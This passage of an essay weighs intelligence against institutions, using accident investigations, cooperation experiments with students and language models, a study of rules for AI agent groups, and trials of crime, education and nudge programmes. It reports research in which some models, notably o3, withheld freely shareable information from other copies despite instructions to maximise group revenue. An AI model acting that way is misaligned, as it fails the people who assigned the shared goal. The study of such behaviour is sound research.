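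A warning sign can look more useful after a failure than it was beforehand. Suppose that a company makes 10,000 changes to its software in a year and one of them causes a disaster. That change had never run on the newest hardware, which an investigator would see as an obvious warning sign, but the same was true of 500 harmless changes. If testing each change takes a day, an engineer would have needed more than a year of work to check all 501 and prevent one failure. Greater intelligence might have let her rank them by danger and test only the worst 20, but an investigation of the one that failed can't show how well she would have ranked them.

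Investigators also have to decide how far back to trace a failure's causes. An investigation of the Arkansas network failure could stop at the technician, the design of the network, the FAA's supervision or the money that Congress did not provide. Each answer suggests a different remedy. Within days of the ground stop, Duffy nearly doubled his funding request to Congress, to $50 billion.

Near-miss reports avoid part of this problem. Pilots and controllers file them when no accident has happened, so analysts can compare dangerous situations that ended well with those that ended badly. But the reports still depend on what people choose to report, and a crew cannot report a mistake it never noticed.

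## Experiments on intelligence, cooperation and rules

Laboratory researchers can put more and less intelligent players in the same situation, or keep the same players and change the rules. This comes closer to rerunning a failure with more intelligent engineers, which accident investigators cannot do. Most of the experiments are simple games in which people or AI systems gain by working together but are tempted not to.

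### Intelligent people in a repeated game

*Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2019) provides the best experimental evidence for the optimists. The researchers gave students at the University of Warwick a test of abstract reasoning, and two days later split them into higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups without telling them the basis for the split. Within each group, pairs played the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table shows the points a player earned.

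| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 48 | 12 |
| Player defects | 50 | 25 |

Defecting earns more whatever the partner does, but two players who both defect get only 25 points each instead of the 48 they would get by both cooperating. After each round, the pair had a 75 percent chance of playing another, so they could expect three more on average. A player who defects against a cooperative partner gains 2 points in that round. If the partner then defects for the rest of the game, the first player loses 23 points a round compared with continued cooperation, or 69 on average.

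The two groups cooperated at similar rates at first. As they played more games with new partners, the higher-scoring group's rate rose to 80 to 90 percent, while the other group's stayed at about 40 percent. The higher scorers were apparently no kinder, since both groups gave similar answers when asked whether they cooperated because it was right or felt nice. The lower scorers were more likely to defect right after both players had cooperated, giving up a long-term gain for 2 points.

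The gap disappeared in games without that temptation. In the stag hunt, two players earn the most if both choose the stag, and neither can then gain by switching to the hare. Both groups soon learned to choose the stag. In the battle of the sexes, the players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. Both groups learned to take turns, the higher scorers slightly faster. When Proto and colleagues added a fair compromise that either player could abandon to gain 4 points, the higher-scoring group again did better.

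In other sessions, higher and lower scorers played together. These mixed groups' cooperation rate did not differ significantly from that of the higher-scoring groups, while the lower-scoring groups cooperated about 14 percent less than the mixed groups. The higher scorers may have taught the others to cooperate by punishing defection more consistently. This gives some reason to hope that some very able people, or machines, could improve how a whole group behaves.

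Intelligence made much less difference when the chance of another round fell to 50 percent. Cooperation could still have benefited players, since a defector now risked losing 23 points on average to gain 2, but cooperation was low in both groups. This result depends on leaving out one of the four higher-scoring sessions, in which cooperation rose.

Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, found that telling players about each other's intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because the more intelligent players placed less trust in less intelligent partners. In one version of the battle of the sexes, disclosure reduced coordination because the more intelligent players tried to force the outcome they preferred.

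These experiments support the claim that intelligence helps people cooperate under rules that reward patience. Because all the players were human, the results don't show whether this holds far outside the human range of intelligence. The Warwick students probably also varied less in ability than the general population.

### Language models that think first and give less

Language models differ more in ability than students do, and they can play the same game thousands of times. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, with simpler ones in a public goods game. Each of four players either keeps some points or puts them in a common pool, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. If all four contribute, they double their points. But each player gets back only half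 of her own contribution, so she does better by keeping her points and sharing what the others give.

| Company | Simpler model | Contributed | Reasoning model | Contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 96% | o1 | 20% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | Flash Thinking | 2% |
| DeepSeek | V3 | 23% | R1 | 0% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99% | The same, with extended thinking | 93% |

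The fall is large in the first two rows, but the models compared there may differ in more than reasoning. The Claude comparison isolates reasoning best because it uses one model with extended thinking switched off and on, and its fall is much smaller. Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o reason in steps, which cut its contributions from 96 percent to 33 percent when it used 15 steps. GPT-4o wrote these steps itself, and in one example the last step was to "ensure self-interest", which would discourage generosity.

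In a single game, a player who cares only about her own points is right to keep them. The reasoning models may have understood this better, as the more intelligent students seem to have understood the repeated game better. But when groups of four played ten rounds, groups of o1 models earned an average of 740 points and groups of GPT-4o models earned 3,932. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its partners, but groups with more o1 models earned less overall. The models were told only that future interactions were uncertain, not that the game would repeat, so o1 could not have calculated in advance that cooperation would earn more points.

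In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model played a 15-round game. Each player received 20 tokens a round to keep or contribute, and the experimenters multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and shared them out. Each player also chose between a group with no sanctions and one whose members could pay to reward or punish each other. Players could see their own previous rounds and what the others had done. The simpler models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed 5.4, and its contributions eventually fell to zero.

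This looks like stronger evidence that reasoning can harm cooperation, but one comparison found the opposite pattern. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues set another reasoning model, o3-mini, to low, medium and high effort, its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens. The high setting had only one run, so the rise may be due to chance, but the result doesn't support the idea that more reasoning reduces contributions.

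### Whether the result holds for models of 2026

Newer experiments suggest that reasoning does not generally make models selfish. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models, most of them from 2025 and early 2026, including three pairs that allow a comparison with and without reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8 percent of the time without reasoning and 39.3 percent with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 percent of the time without reasoning and 26.5 percent with it. DeepSeek's reasoning model cooperated slightly more than its simpler one. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (August 2026) likewise found that Gemini models cooperated at similar rates in a prisoner's dilemma at four levels of reasoning effort.

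Cooperation depended more on which company made a model than on whether the model reasoned. Average cooperation ranged from 1.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. This range is partly misleading, because the most expensive models played only against fixed strategies, while the cheaper ones also played each other. In the rounds that Affonso analysed, Opus's partners had cooperated in the previous round 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for Haiku's. Opus almost always copied its partner's previous move. If both models' partners had cooperated half the time, Opus would have cooperated in about 49 percent of rounds and Haiku in about 37 percent, a much smaller gap than the one between their actual averages of 71.5 and 39.8 percent. GPT-5 Nano would still have been near the bottom, because it defected whatever its partner did.

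Newer models also seem better at judging when cooperation makes sense. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng et al., 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 over 20 rounds against scripted partners. The models cooperated 91 percent of the time with generous partners and 18 percent with exploitative ones. In another game, where cooperating was best for each player whatever the other did, the newer models always cooperated, while older models did so only about 60 percent of the time. De Melo and colleagues note that the two generations also differ in size and training, so reasoning may not be the cause.

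The last round of a game tests whether a player cooperates only to avoid retaliation. Against generous partners, Claude always cooperated in the last round and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if its partner had a good reputation, but Affonso found that Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in the last of ten rounds. Such differences make it risky to judge a model's character by its score in one game.

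These results fit the human ones fairly well. A capable player can see when cooperation pays, but how it uses that knowledge depends on its aims, which the company's training helps to shape. Framing may also help. *SODE* (2026) reports that encouraging a reasoning model to think about the long run made it cooperate more steadily with generous partners, but had little effect on a model without reasoning.

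Training can also make a model less cooperative, and a change of rules can prevent this. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a model trained on rewards that depended on how well a whole group did. Its contributions in a public goods game peaked after 100 steps of training, collapsed by step 150 and only partly recovered by step 200. When players could punish each other, contributions stayed near the maximum throughout. Unlike the Warwick students, the model also chose the stag less and less often in a stag hunt, and its reasoning increasingly mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff.

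### Failing to help when help is free

In a prisoner's dilemma, a defector may be pursuing her own interest. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes an experiment that removed this reason to defect. Ten copies of a model worked on tasks that required information held by other copies. Sending information carried no penalty, and the instructions told every copy to maximise the group's total revenue. A simple program that asked for everything it needed and answered every request completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

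Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved 79 percent of that, OpenAI's o3-mini 50 percent, and OpenAI's more capable o3 only 17 percent. General ability correlated only weakly with success across the eight models (0.16), though eight is too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

Yadav and colleagues then automated one side of the exchange at a time. When a program answered all requests, o3 reached 95 percent of the maximum, so it could ask for information and finish tasks. When a program made the requests and o3 had to answer them, it reached 15 percent. They concluded that o3 was withholding information. That is probably part of the explanation, but the automatic requests may also have been harder to handle. o3-mini answered 95 percent of requests in the ordinary game, yet it fell from 50 percent of the maximum to 17 percent when a program made the requests.

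Small changes in the rules helped. Clear instructions about when to ask, send and submit roughly doubled the output of models that were poor at carrying out the task, and a small bonus for sharing helped those that withheld information. The models date from 2025, and nobody has shown that the strongest current ones still have this problem. But o3 could already solve hard mathematical problems, so its failure at such an easy task is good evidence that this ability does not guarantee that a model will cooperate well.

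### Better with numbers, further apart on politics

People can also use reasoning to serve their loyalties. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) showed Americans the results of an imaginary skin cream trial and asked whether the cream had helped.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

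Of the people who used the cream, 75 percent got better, compared with 84 percent of those who did not use it. The cream seems to work at first glance because 223 is the largest number. As expected, people who were good with numbers were more likely to see that the recovery rate was lower with the cream.

Other participants saw the same numbers presented as the results of a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The ban appeared to reduce crime in some versions and increase it in others. These participants were more likely to find the right answer when it suited their politics, by about 25 percentage points among the less numerate and about 45 points among the most numerate. This is probably because people accept a first impression they like and check one they dislike, and only numerate people can find the error when they check.

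Kahan and colleagues inferred that better reasoning would not end public disputes over risk. They pointed out that reasoning to fit the views of one's group can make sense for the individual. One voter's opinion on guns has almost no effect on policy, but disagreeing with her friends may seriously damage her friendships. If everyone reasons this way, the public ignores good evidence, much as everyone in a public goods game can end up poorer by keeping their points.

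Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. Cristina Ballarini and Steven Sloman did not find the effect in 2017, but Kahan and Peters replied the same year with a larger study that did. *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, by Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, tested the effect on views about immigration and found some politically motivated reasoning but no sign that the most numerate people were more polarised. In 2023 Michael Stagnaro and colleagues found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large, representative American sample. People therefore probably do read data in a partisan way, but it is doubtful that more numerate people generally do so more. These studies give little reason to expect numeracy alone to remove the bias.

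### Groups that miss what their members know

A group can also fail when its members are honest and want the same thing. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus showed this in an experiment now called a hidden profile. Suppose three people are hiring. Candidate A has six strengths, but each panel member knows only two of them, with no overlap. Candidate B has three strengths, which everyone knows. Each member prefers B because they know of three strengths for B and only two for A, although together they know of six for A.

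Discussion often fails to solve this. One reason is probability. If each person in a group of three has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any fact she knows, a fact that only one person knows has a 30 percent chance of coming up, while a fact that all three know has a 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent, chance. The group therefore talks mostly about what everyone already knew. Li Lu and colleagues reviewed 65 such studies in 2012 and found that groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members had all the information.

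More able people might do better by remembering more of their facts or realising that others know different facts. If the chance of mentioning a fact rose from 30 to 60 percent, twice as many of A's strengths would come up. But a rule that each member must read out her whole list would bring up all of them without requiring anyone to be clever. Stasser and colleagues found in 2000 that groups also pool information better when members know who has which kind.

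### Han's test of models against rules

*When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) applied these ideas to groups of AI systems and varied the model and the rules separately. Han defines an institution as any rule about who sees which information, which reports the group accepts, how the group updates its shared record, or how the final decision-maker sees that record. This definition is narrower than the usual one because it excludes courts, elections and money.

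Extra rules can help for uninteresting reasons, for example because they give the models more chances to think. Han therefore compared many of them with ordinary models that had the same number of calls, a call being one request to a model. Han also broke the mechanism that each rule was supposed to rely on. For example, one rule sent questions to the agents with the right credentials, and in the broken version the credentials no longer showed who knew what. The measure of a rule's value was

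(gain from the working rule) − (gain from the broken rule)

If the working rule raised accuracy by 50 points and the broken one by 15, only 35 points would count.

#### Missing and false information

One task resembles a hidden profile. It has 12 possible answers and 16 clue cards, each giving one fact, such as that the answer is neither K nor E. No single card is enough to identify the answer. Under the best rules, four copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, each received four different cards and recorded the facts on them. The system checked every record against its card and put the valid ones in a shared table, which a fifth model call used to choose an answer. This group answered every problem correctly.

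Five calls to Llama 3.3 70B, a model almost nine times as large, scored 58 percentage points lower (95 percent confidence interval 44 to 72), which implies a score of about 42 percent. The large model had partial sets of clues and no shared table.

When Han gave the small models a poorer division of the cards, they did worse.

| Small models and cards for each | Decisive clues in the table | Problems the table could settle | Accuracy |
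|---|---|---|---|
| 3 models, 2 cards | 36% | 0% | 26% |
| 3 models, 4 cards | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 4 models, 4 different cards | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Accuracy depended on whether the clues reached the final decision-maker. However well the large model reasoned, it could not recover a fact from a card that nobody passed on, so it had little chance on many problems. The experiment is good evidence that rules for sharing information can matter more than model size. It isn't evidence that the small model reasons better, and the large one might also have scored 100 percent with the same table.

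In a second task, several reports repeated the same mistake. Voting among models, sampling more answers and letting the models debate all tended to preserve it, just as similar programs that vote on an answer often fail together. Checking each report against the original record worked much better. The small model using this rule scored 68 points higher (55 to 81) than four calls to the large model.

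The check had to examine the report's content. Han inserted one false report in the correct format and tested two rules. One rule checked only the format, while the other checked the report against the record. The second was 50 points more accurate (30 to 70). Many organisations check only the format, for instance when they confirm that a contractor has filled in a safety form but don't visit the site.

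#### Sanctions that nobody can apply

Some of Han's agents could gain by lying and reporting an option that benefited only them. Without inspections, the group was right 26.5 percent of the time. Inspecting a tenth of reports and punishing false ones raised the group's accuracy to 53.5 percent. This helped more than improving the agents' private information, which left the group 13.5 points less accurate.

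In Han's simulations, sanctions produced no gain, however severe, when an inspector could not tell true reports from false ones. This is unsurprising, because a program that never detects a violation never applies the punishment. But it illustrates that a law against lying does little about facts that only one person can know, such as the private valuations that limit bargaining. Han also tried the set-up with language models, but they reported honestly in all 2,400 decisions, so it gave no evidence about how they respond to sanctions.

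#### When a better model makes a rule unnecessary

The strongest evidence against the institutional side comes from the same paper. Han tested three more capable models in three settings: keeping a record up to date, finding the agent with the right expertise, and dealing with reports from agents who might lie. DeepSeek V3.2 still gained a lot from the rules, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gained somewhat less. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained nothing in any of the three settings. Han attributes this to its ability to work out from the raw information what the rules would have provided.

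This is consistent with the card experiment. In these three settings the model had the raw information, so a good enough reasoner could organise it alone, whereas in the card experiment some of the information never arrived. With only ten problems per condition, Han might have missed a small benefit for Claude, but Claude clearly did not get the large benefits that weaker models did.

Rules designed by hand had other weaknesses. In a test of finding passages that answer a question, Han's hand-made map of topic links found 13.5 percentage points more of the relevant evidence than a simple word search, but a learned ranking system found 7 points more than the map. Presenting the same passages in the shared record's format also reduced accuracy by about 7 points compared with listing them in order. A company that wrote elaborate procedures for its AI systems in 2025 may therefore find that some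 of those procedures now slow better models down.

### From small games to societies

Han chose tasks in which information was missing, false or hard to check, then tested rules designed for those problems. This is a sensible way to show that rules can matter more than intelligence, but it cannot show how often they do. On difficult mathematical problems, a better model would help far more than a shared table. Trials of real programmes can provide more evidence about what goes wrong in a school or clinic.

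Language models are also uncertain evidence of how people behave. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) found that several open-source models did not match how people change their behaviour when they keep the same partner instead of meeting new ones. Those models may still be useful for studying how groups of AI systems will behave, which is becoming a practical question.

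In both the human and AI experiments, players did better when they could see each other's past actions and respond to them. Greater intelligence raised cooperation among the Warwick students, had no consistent effect among language models, and made some of Han's rules unnecessary. These results differ partly because the students all wanted points for themselves, while companies have trained their models to do somewhat different things.

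In nearly all these games, the researchers supplied the rules and enforced them perfectly and for free. Players could not bribe the inspector and did not have to win an election to introduce inspections. More intelligent players might be better at choosing rules, but few of the experiments tested this. The game that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave to language models does, because players choose between a group that can punish its members and one that cannot. In the original human version, published in 2006 by Özgür Gürerk and colleagues, most people at first avoided the group with punishment. They could see how much both groups earned, and by the end about 93 percent had joined it. GPT-4o chose that group 98 percent of the time, but o1-mini, despite its greater ability to reason, chose it only 28 percent of the time.

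## Field trials of social programmes

A social programme needs money, staff and people willing to take part. A randomised trial can show whether a plan works under these conditions. Researchers decide by lottery which people, schools or neighbourhoods get the programme, then compare them with the rest. Without the lottery, a useless programme can look effective. If the keenest job-seekers sign up for a training course, they will find work more often than people who didn't sign up, even if the course taught them nothing.

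### Rossi's iron law

After decades of reading evaluations of social programmes, the American sociologist Peter Rossi proposed an "Iron Law" that the expected net impact of any large social programme is zero (*The Iron Law Of Evaluation And Other Metallic Rules*, 1987). Net impact means the change beyond what would have happened anyway. His "Stainless Steel Law" added that better evaluations are more likely to find no effect, because they don't count it as an effect when a programme attracts people who would have done well without it.

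Rossi called this picture slightly exaggerated and listed exceptions, including American old-age pensions. Nobody had tested the pensions rigorously, because nobody doubted that sending retired people money raised their incomes. Governments tend to run trials of programmes they are unsure about, so trial results probably overstate how often social policy fails.

In *The “Iron Law of Evaluation” Reconsidered*, Rossi (2003) withdrew the laws as he had first stated them. He admitted that he had based them on impressions from his reading and had never counted the results. By then he knew of many well-run evaluations that had found real benefits, though he still believed most found little or none.

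Rossi also thought that the legislators, judges and officials who designed most programmes often knew less about the problem than social scientists, who did not know much either. The Kennedy administration apparently created community mental health centres without consulting the National Institute of Mental Health, which then had to run the programme. The failures of programmes designed this way are poor evidence about what the most capable designers could do.

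### Trials of crime programmes

*Cause, Effect, and the Structure of the Social World* (Stevenson, 2023) draws on a survey by the criminologists David Farrington and Brandon Welsh of 122 randomised trials of programmes to reduce crime, including boot camps, counselling, job training and drug courts. Only 29 of the trials, or 24 percent, found a statistically significant benefit. In 77 of them, or 63 percent, the measured effect was beneficial, whether or not it was statistically significant.

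This is a poor record, but better than the iron law implies. If no programme had any effect, only about three of the 122 trials would have found a significant benefit by luck. Many of the trials were also too small to detect a modest effect reliably. If each trial had a 40 percent chance of detecting a real, worthwhile benefit, we would expect about 29 successes if more than half of the programmes worked. If the chance was 80 percent, the usual target, the same result would imply that just over a quarter worked. The true share may be lower in both cases, because researchers often fail to publish disappointing results.

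Megan Stevenson, an economist who teaches law at the University of Virginia, has better evidence from repeats of the most promising trials. In Minneapolis in the early 1980s, police officers answering calls about domestic violence arrested some suspects, chosen at random, and gave the others advice or sent them away for a time. The arrested men were less likely to offend again over the next six months. Rossi listed this as one of his exceptions. Six later trials repeated the experiment, and only one found a significant benefit.

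Project HOPE in Hawaii immediately jailed people for a short time whenever they broke the terms of their probation. It greatly reduced drug use, and about 160 places copied it. Researchers then tested the approach at five other sites and found no improvement over ordinary probation. In Chicago, a counselling programme called Becoming a Man taught teenage boys to slow down before reacting and cut arrests for violent crime by 45 to 50 percent. The effect on later groups was close to zero. Researchers suspected that the programme could not find enough good counsellors as it grew.

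Able people designed and tested these programmes, so lack of ability does not explain their poor results. Stevenson concludes that social life is full of "stabilizers", forces that push people back towards the path they were already on. She compares a participant to an orange that is pushed up the side of a bowl and rolls back when released. A job-training course may give a former prisoner temporary work, but whatever made it hard for him to find a job before remains afterwards.

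Stevenson acknowledges that the word describes the pattern but does not explain it. A trial that finds no effect cannot by itself show that something counteracted the course, because the course may have taught nothing useful.

### What did work

The magazine Vital City invited other researchers to respond. The criminologist Aaron Chalfin accepted most of Stevenson's facts, but argued in *Is Transformational Change the Only Thing That Matters?* that she had played down the successes. The successes he lists include extra police patrols on the streets with the most crime, clearing and planting vacant lots, better street lighting and summer jobs for teenagers. He asks why an improvement of 5 or 10 percent should not count. Some improvements have been larger. In a trial at New York public housing developments, Chalfin and colleagues found that bright temporary lights reduced serious outdoor crime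 at night by about 36 percent.

In *It's Hard to Change People*, published in Vital City, the economist Alex Tabarrok argued from these results that programmes do better when they change people's circumstances than when they try to change what people want. The lighting and patrol results fit this well. He thinks summer jobs work mainly by keeping teenagers out of trouble while the jobs last. But a Chicago trial found 43 percent fewer arrests for violent crime over 16 months, much longer than the jobs lasted. The jobs did not improve later earnings or schooling, which supports Stevenson's view that a single small intervention rarely transforms a life.

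Another reply, Vital City's *The Case for Optimism*, gives the example of text-message reminders of court dates. In 2020 Alissa Fishbane and colleagues reported that such messages reduced missed appearances in New York by 21 percent. Courts had mostly responded to missed appearances by issuing arrest warrants, and trying reminders depended on somebody realising that many of these people had just forgotten. The messages cost almost nothing, so in this case the obstacle seems to have been the lack of a good idea.

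The health economist Sherry Glied doubts that many large, easy remedies for social problems remain. Conversable Economist's *pushback on pessimism about randomized controlled trials* (2024) quotes her argument that most social problems are very old, and that earlier reformers would have found any such remedy. This is a good reason to expect modest gains from familiar methods, even with much more intelligent planners. It applies less well to new methods, such as text messaging, that earlier reformers did not have.

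Doleac (2024) says in *Why Crime Matters, and What to Do about It* that spending on children's early health and education is extremely effective at reducing crime. Stevenson agrees that programmes for the young succeed somewhat more often, but adds that the best early results, from small American preschools, have been hard to reproduce in larger programmes.

### Wrong ideas and careless delivery

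A trial can find no effect because the idea behind the programme was wrong, staff delivered it badly, people resisted it, or the trial was too small to detect the benefit. Greater intelligence would help more in some of these cases than in others.

Some wrong ideas come from poor reasoning. Rossi describes an American experiment that offered poor families a rent subsidy if they moved to better housing. Few moved. For many, the cost of moving used up most of the gain, and the families found homes acceptable even when they failed the officials' standards. A careful designer could have found the first problem with simple arithmetic and the second by asking the families.

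In other cases nobody knew enough. Rossi wrote that social scientists had only the vaguest ideas about why American crime had risen so steeply in the 1970s. The designers of Project HOPE had a sensible theory and an excellent first trial, and it is hard to see how they could have deduced that anything would go wrong.

Better judgement would still save time. In an interview reported in Davis Vanguard's *Jennifer Doleac Says Criminal Justice Reform Must Follow Evidence, Not Assumptions* (2026), the economist Jennifer Doleac said that reformers should try many things and expect most of their good ideas to fail. If one idea in ten works, a reformer needs ten trials on average to find a success. Judgement good enough to double that rate would cut the average to five.

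Nancy La Vigne, who then led the US Justice Department's research agency, argued in Vital City's *The Titanium Law of Evaluation* that researchers often blame an idea for failures caused by careless delivery. Relatively few evaluations of crime programmes check even the basics, such as whether staff did what the plan required.

Rossi gives an example of a mistake that was easy to foresee. In Baltimore, researchers gave newly released prisoners small payments for three months, and re-arrests fell by 8 percent. State employment agencies then ran the scheme in Texas and Georgia. They paid people only while they were out of work, as they did with ordinary unemployment benefit, so the payments encouraged former prisoners to stay unemployed, and the reduction in re-arrests disappeared. A more intelligent official would probably have foreseen this, but she would also have needed the authority to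 change the agencies' rules.

### One programme, two employers

*Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial that compared two ways of delivering the same contract teacher programme. Schools hire contract teachers for a fixed term and pay them much less than civil servants. Earlier trials had found that such teachers improved children's learning, perhaps because they could lose their jobs if they taught badly.

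The researchers chose 192 state primary schools across the country. By lottery, 64 got a contract teacher through the charity World Vision, 64 got one through the government, and 64 got none. Teachers under the charity and the government had identical contracts. The table combines the researchers' figures with those in J-PAL's *The Effect of a Contract Teacher Program Scale-up on Student Learning*. (J-PAL is a research network that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes.)

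| | Charity | Government |
|---|---|---|
| Months with a teacher in post, out of 17 | 13.0 | 11.6 |
| Teachers' attendance in class | 73% | 63% |
| Average delay in pay | 2 months | 3 months |
| Schools that had a monitoring visit | 96% | 85% |
| Gain in test scores, in standard deviations | 0.18 | 0.02 |

A gain of 0.18 standard deviations would move a child from the middle of the class to about the 57th percentile. The government's gain was indistinguishable from zero.

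The government delivered the programme less well, but it also met resistance from the teachers' union. In October 2010, four months after the trial began, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers nationwide. The union demanded permanent jobs and union wages for all of them. Teachers in the government's part of the trial identified more with the union and were less likely to believe that keeping their jobs depended on their work. If they expected to become permanent whatever they did, the contract no longer gave them a reason to teach better.

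The contrast in the table between the charity and the government depends on adjusting the scores for how well each school did before the trial. Without that adjustment, the gains were 0.15 for the charity and 0.12 for the government, a difference that could easily be chance. Bold and colleagues have good reason to adjust, since the lottery happened to produce groups with different starting scores, but the government's failure is not certain.

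The trial also tested variations in pay, hiring and training. The most effective government-run version combined higher pay, central hiring and training for the parents and staff who oversaw the teacher. It raised scores by 0.53 standard deviations, though in only four schools. So a better design might well have worked under the government too. The ministry had hired the 18,000 teachers before the results were available, and did not use this design for them.

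More intelligent officials could have foreseen the union's reaction and perhaps negotiated before announcing the jobs. They could also have designed a faster payroll system. But the expansion came early because of political pressure from outside the ministry, and they would have needed some way to resist that pressure.

### Trials too small to tell

Social programmes sometimes disappoint at scale because the first result was misleading. Nudges are small changes to how a choice is presented, such as a clearer letter about an unpaid bill. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) collected all 126 trials, covering 23 million people, by two of the largest American nudge units, which design such changes for governments. In trials published in academic journals, nudges had raised the share of people who did what the designers wanted by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4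 points in the nudge units' trials.

"RCTs to Scale" estimates that about 70 percent of the gap between the effects of nudges in academic journals and in government trials arose because journals mostly publish striking results, a problem that small trials make worse. Differences between the nudges themselves explain most of the rest, so little of the gap seems to come from governments carrying out the nudges badly.

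Suppose that 17.5 percent of people normally reply to a letter and that a new version truly raises the reply rate by 1.4 percentage points. A researcher sends each version to 400 people. With groups that small, a difference must be at least about 5.3 points to be statistically significant. If journals accept only significant results, they will publish her trial only when chance has made the effect look at least nearly four times as large as it is.

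The number of people that she needs in each group is roughly

n = 16p(1 − p)/d²

where *p* is the normal reply rate and *d* is the difference she wants to detect. Here that comes to about 12,000. This gives her an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. A better statistician can do the calculation and refuse to run the small trial, and can sometimes get more from the same data. She cannot make 400 replies as informative as 12,000.

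A gain of 1.4 percentage points is still worth having. A city that writes to a million residents would get 14,000 more replies just by rewording the letter.

### Evidence that cities did not use

Cities do not always adopt changes that work in trials. In 2024 Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos followed up 73 trials that 30 American cities had run with a nudge unit. The cities adopted the new message after only 27 percent of the trials, and the strength of the evidence had little effect on whether they did.

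The most important factor was whether the city already sent a letter of that kind. Cities kept the improvement 67 percent of the time when the trial had changed an existing letter, but only 12 percent of the time when it had introduced a new one. Somebody has to send a new letter every year, and after the trial that may be nobody's job. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to this kind of inertia.

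A good planner can use the finding by looking for ways to improve letters that already go out. She would still be unlikely to get an idea adopted that needs a new office and a permanent budget, unless someone with authority over the budget agreed.

### How the world got rid of smallpox

Rossi wrote that no social programme had ever been as effective as the smallpox vaccine. Stevenson accepts that medicine is different, and thinks public health may be too. But the vaccine did not end the disease by itself. The English doctor Edward Jenner tested vaccination in 1796, yet smallpox still infected an estimated 10 to 15 million people in 1967.

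Rich countries had mostly eliminated smallpox by then through mass vaccination. The old liquid vaccine spoiled quickly in hot countries. In the 1950s Leslie Collier, working in London, developed a way to mass-produce a freeze-dried vaccine that survived tropical heat for a month or more. In the 1960s Benjamin Rubin, at an American drug company, devised a forked needle that used about a quarter as much vaccine and that people could learn to use in minutes.

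When the World Health Organization (WHO) began its final campaign against smallpox in 1967, it aimed to vaccinate at least 80 percent of the people in each affected country. William Foege, an American doctor in eastern Nigeria, had faced an outbreak in December 1966 with too little vaccine to reach that share. He asked missionaries with radios to find out which villages had cases. His team then vaccinated people in those villages and in the places where the disease seemed likely to spread next. The outbreak ended although fewer than half of the region's people had been vaccinated.

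Simple arithmetic shows why this can work. Suppose each patient would normally infect five others. Mass vaccination would have to protect 80 percent of the population to reduce that number to one. If health workers instead reach enough of each patient's contacts to prevent 85 percent of infections, each patient infects 0.75 people on average. A thousand cases would shrink to one after 24 rounds of infection, or about a year for smallpox. Far fewer people need the vaccine, but the workers must know where the patients are.

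In India, the hard part of eradicating smallpox was finding the cases. The country had run a mass vaccination programme since 1962 and still had epidemics. In autumn 1973 health workers began searching village by village, and the first searches in two northern states found thousands of cases that official reports had missed. The campaign's leaders kept changing their methods as results came in. Searchers carried a picture of a child with smallpox so that villagers would know what to report, the government offered rewards, and guards stood outside patients' houses to keep visitors away. India's last case occurred in May 1975. The last person in the world to catch smallpox naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, in October 1977.

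Nobody tested the campaign with a randomised trial, but there is little doubt that it worked, since a disease thousands of years old vanished in about ten years. It is harder to divide the credit between the vaccine and the way it was used. The vaccine was essential, and was a major achievement of medical research. Foege's strategy was a clever idea that made a scarce vaccine go much further, which is what optimists expect from intelligence, but it also needed a great deal of fresh information and tens of thousands of people to collect it.

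Smallpox was an unusually good target as well. No animal carried it, nearly every patient had a visible rash, and one vaccination protected people for years. The WHO's campaign to eradicate malaria, which began in 1955, had capable scientists and a powerful insecticide. But the WHO gave up the worldwide goal in 1969, after mosquitoes had become resistant and many countries could not keep up the work.

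Few people profited from smallpox, whereas the gangs in Fukuyama's example profit from selling water. Some families still refused the vaccine, and better planning did not overcome all of this resistance. The historian Paul Greenough has documented vaccinators in South Asia who broke into homes and used force.

### Trials of AI in schools and clinics

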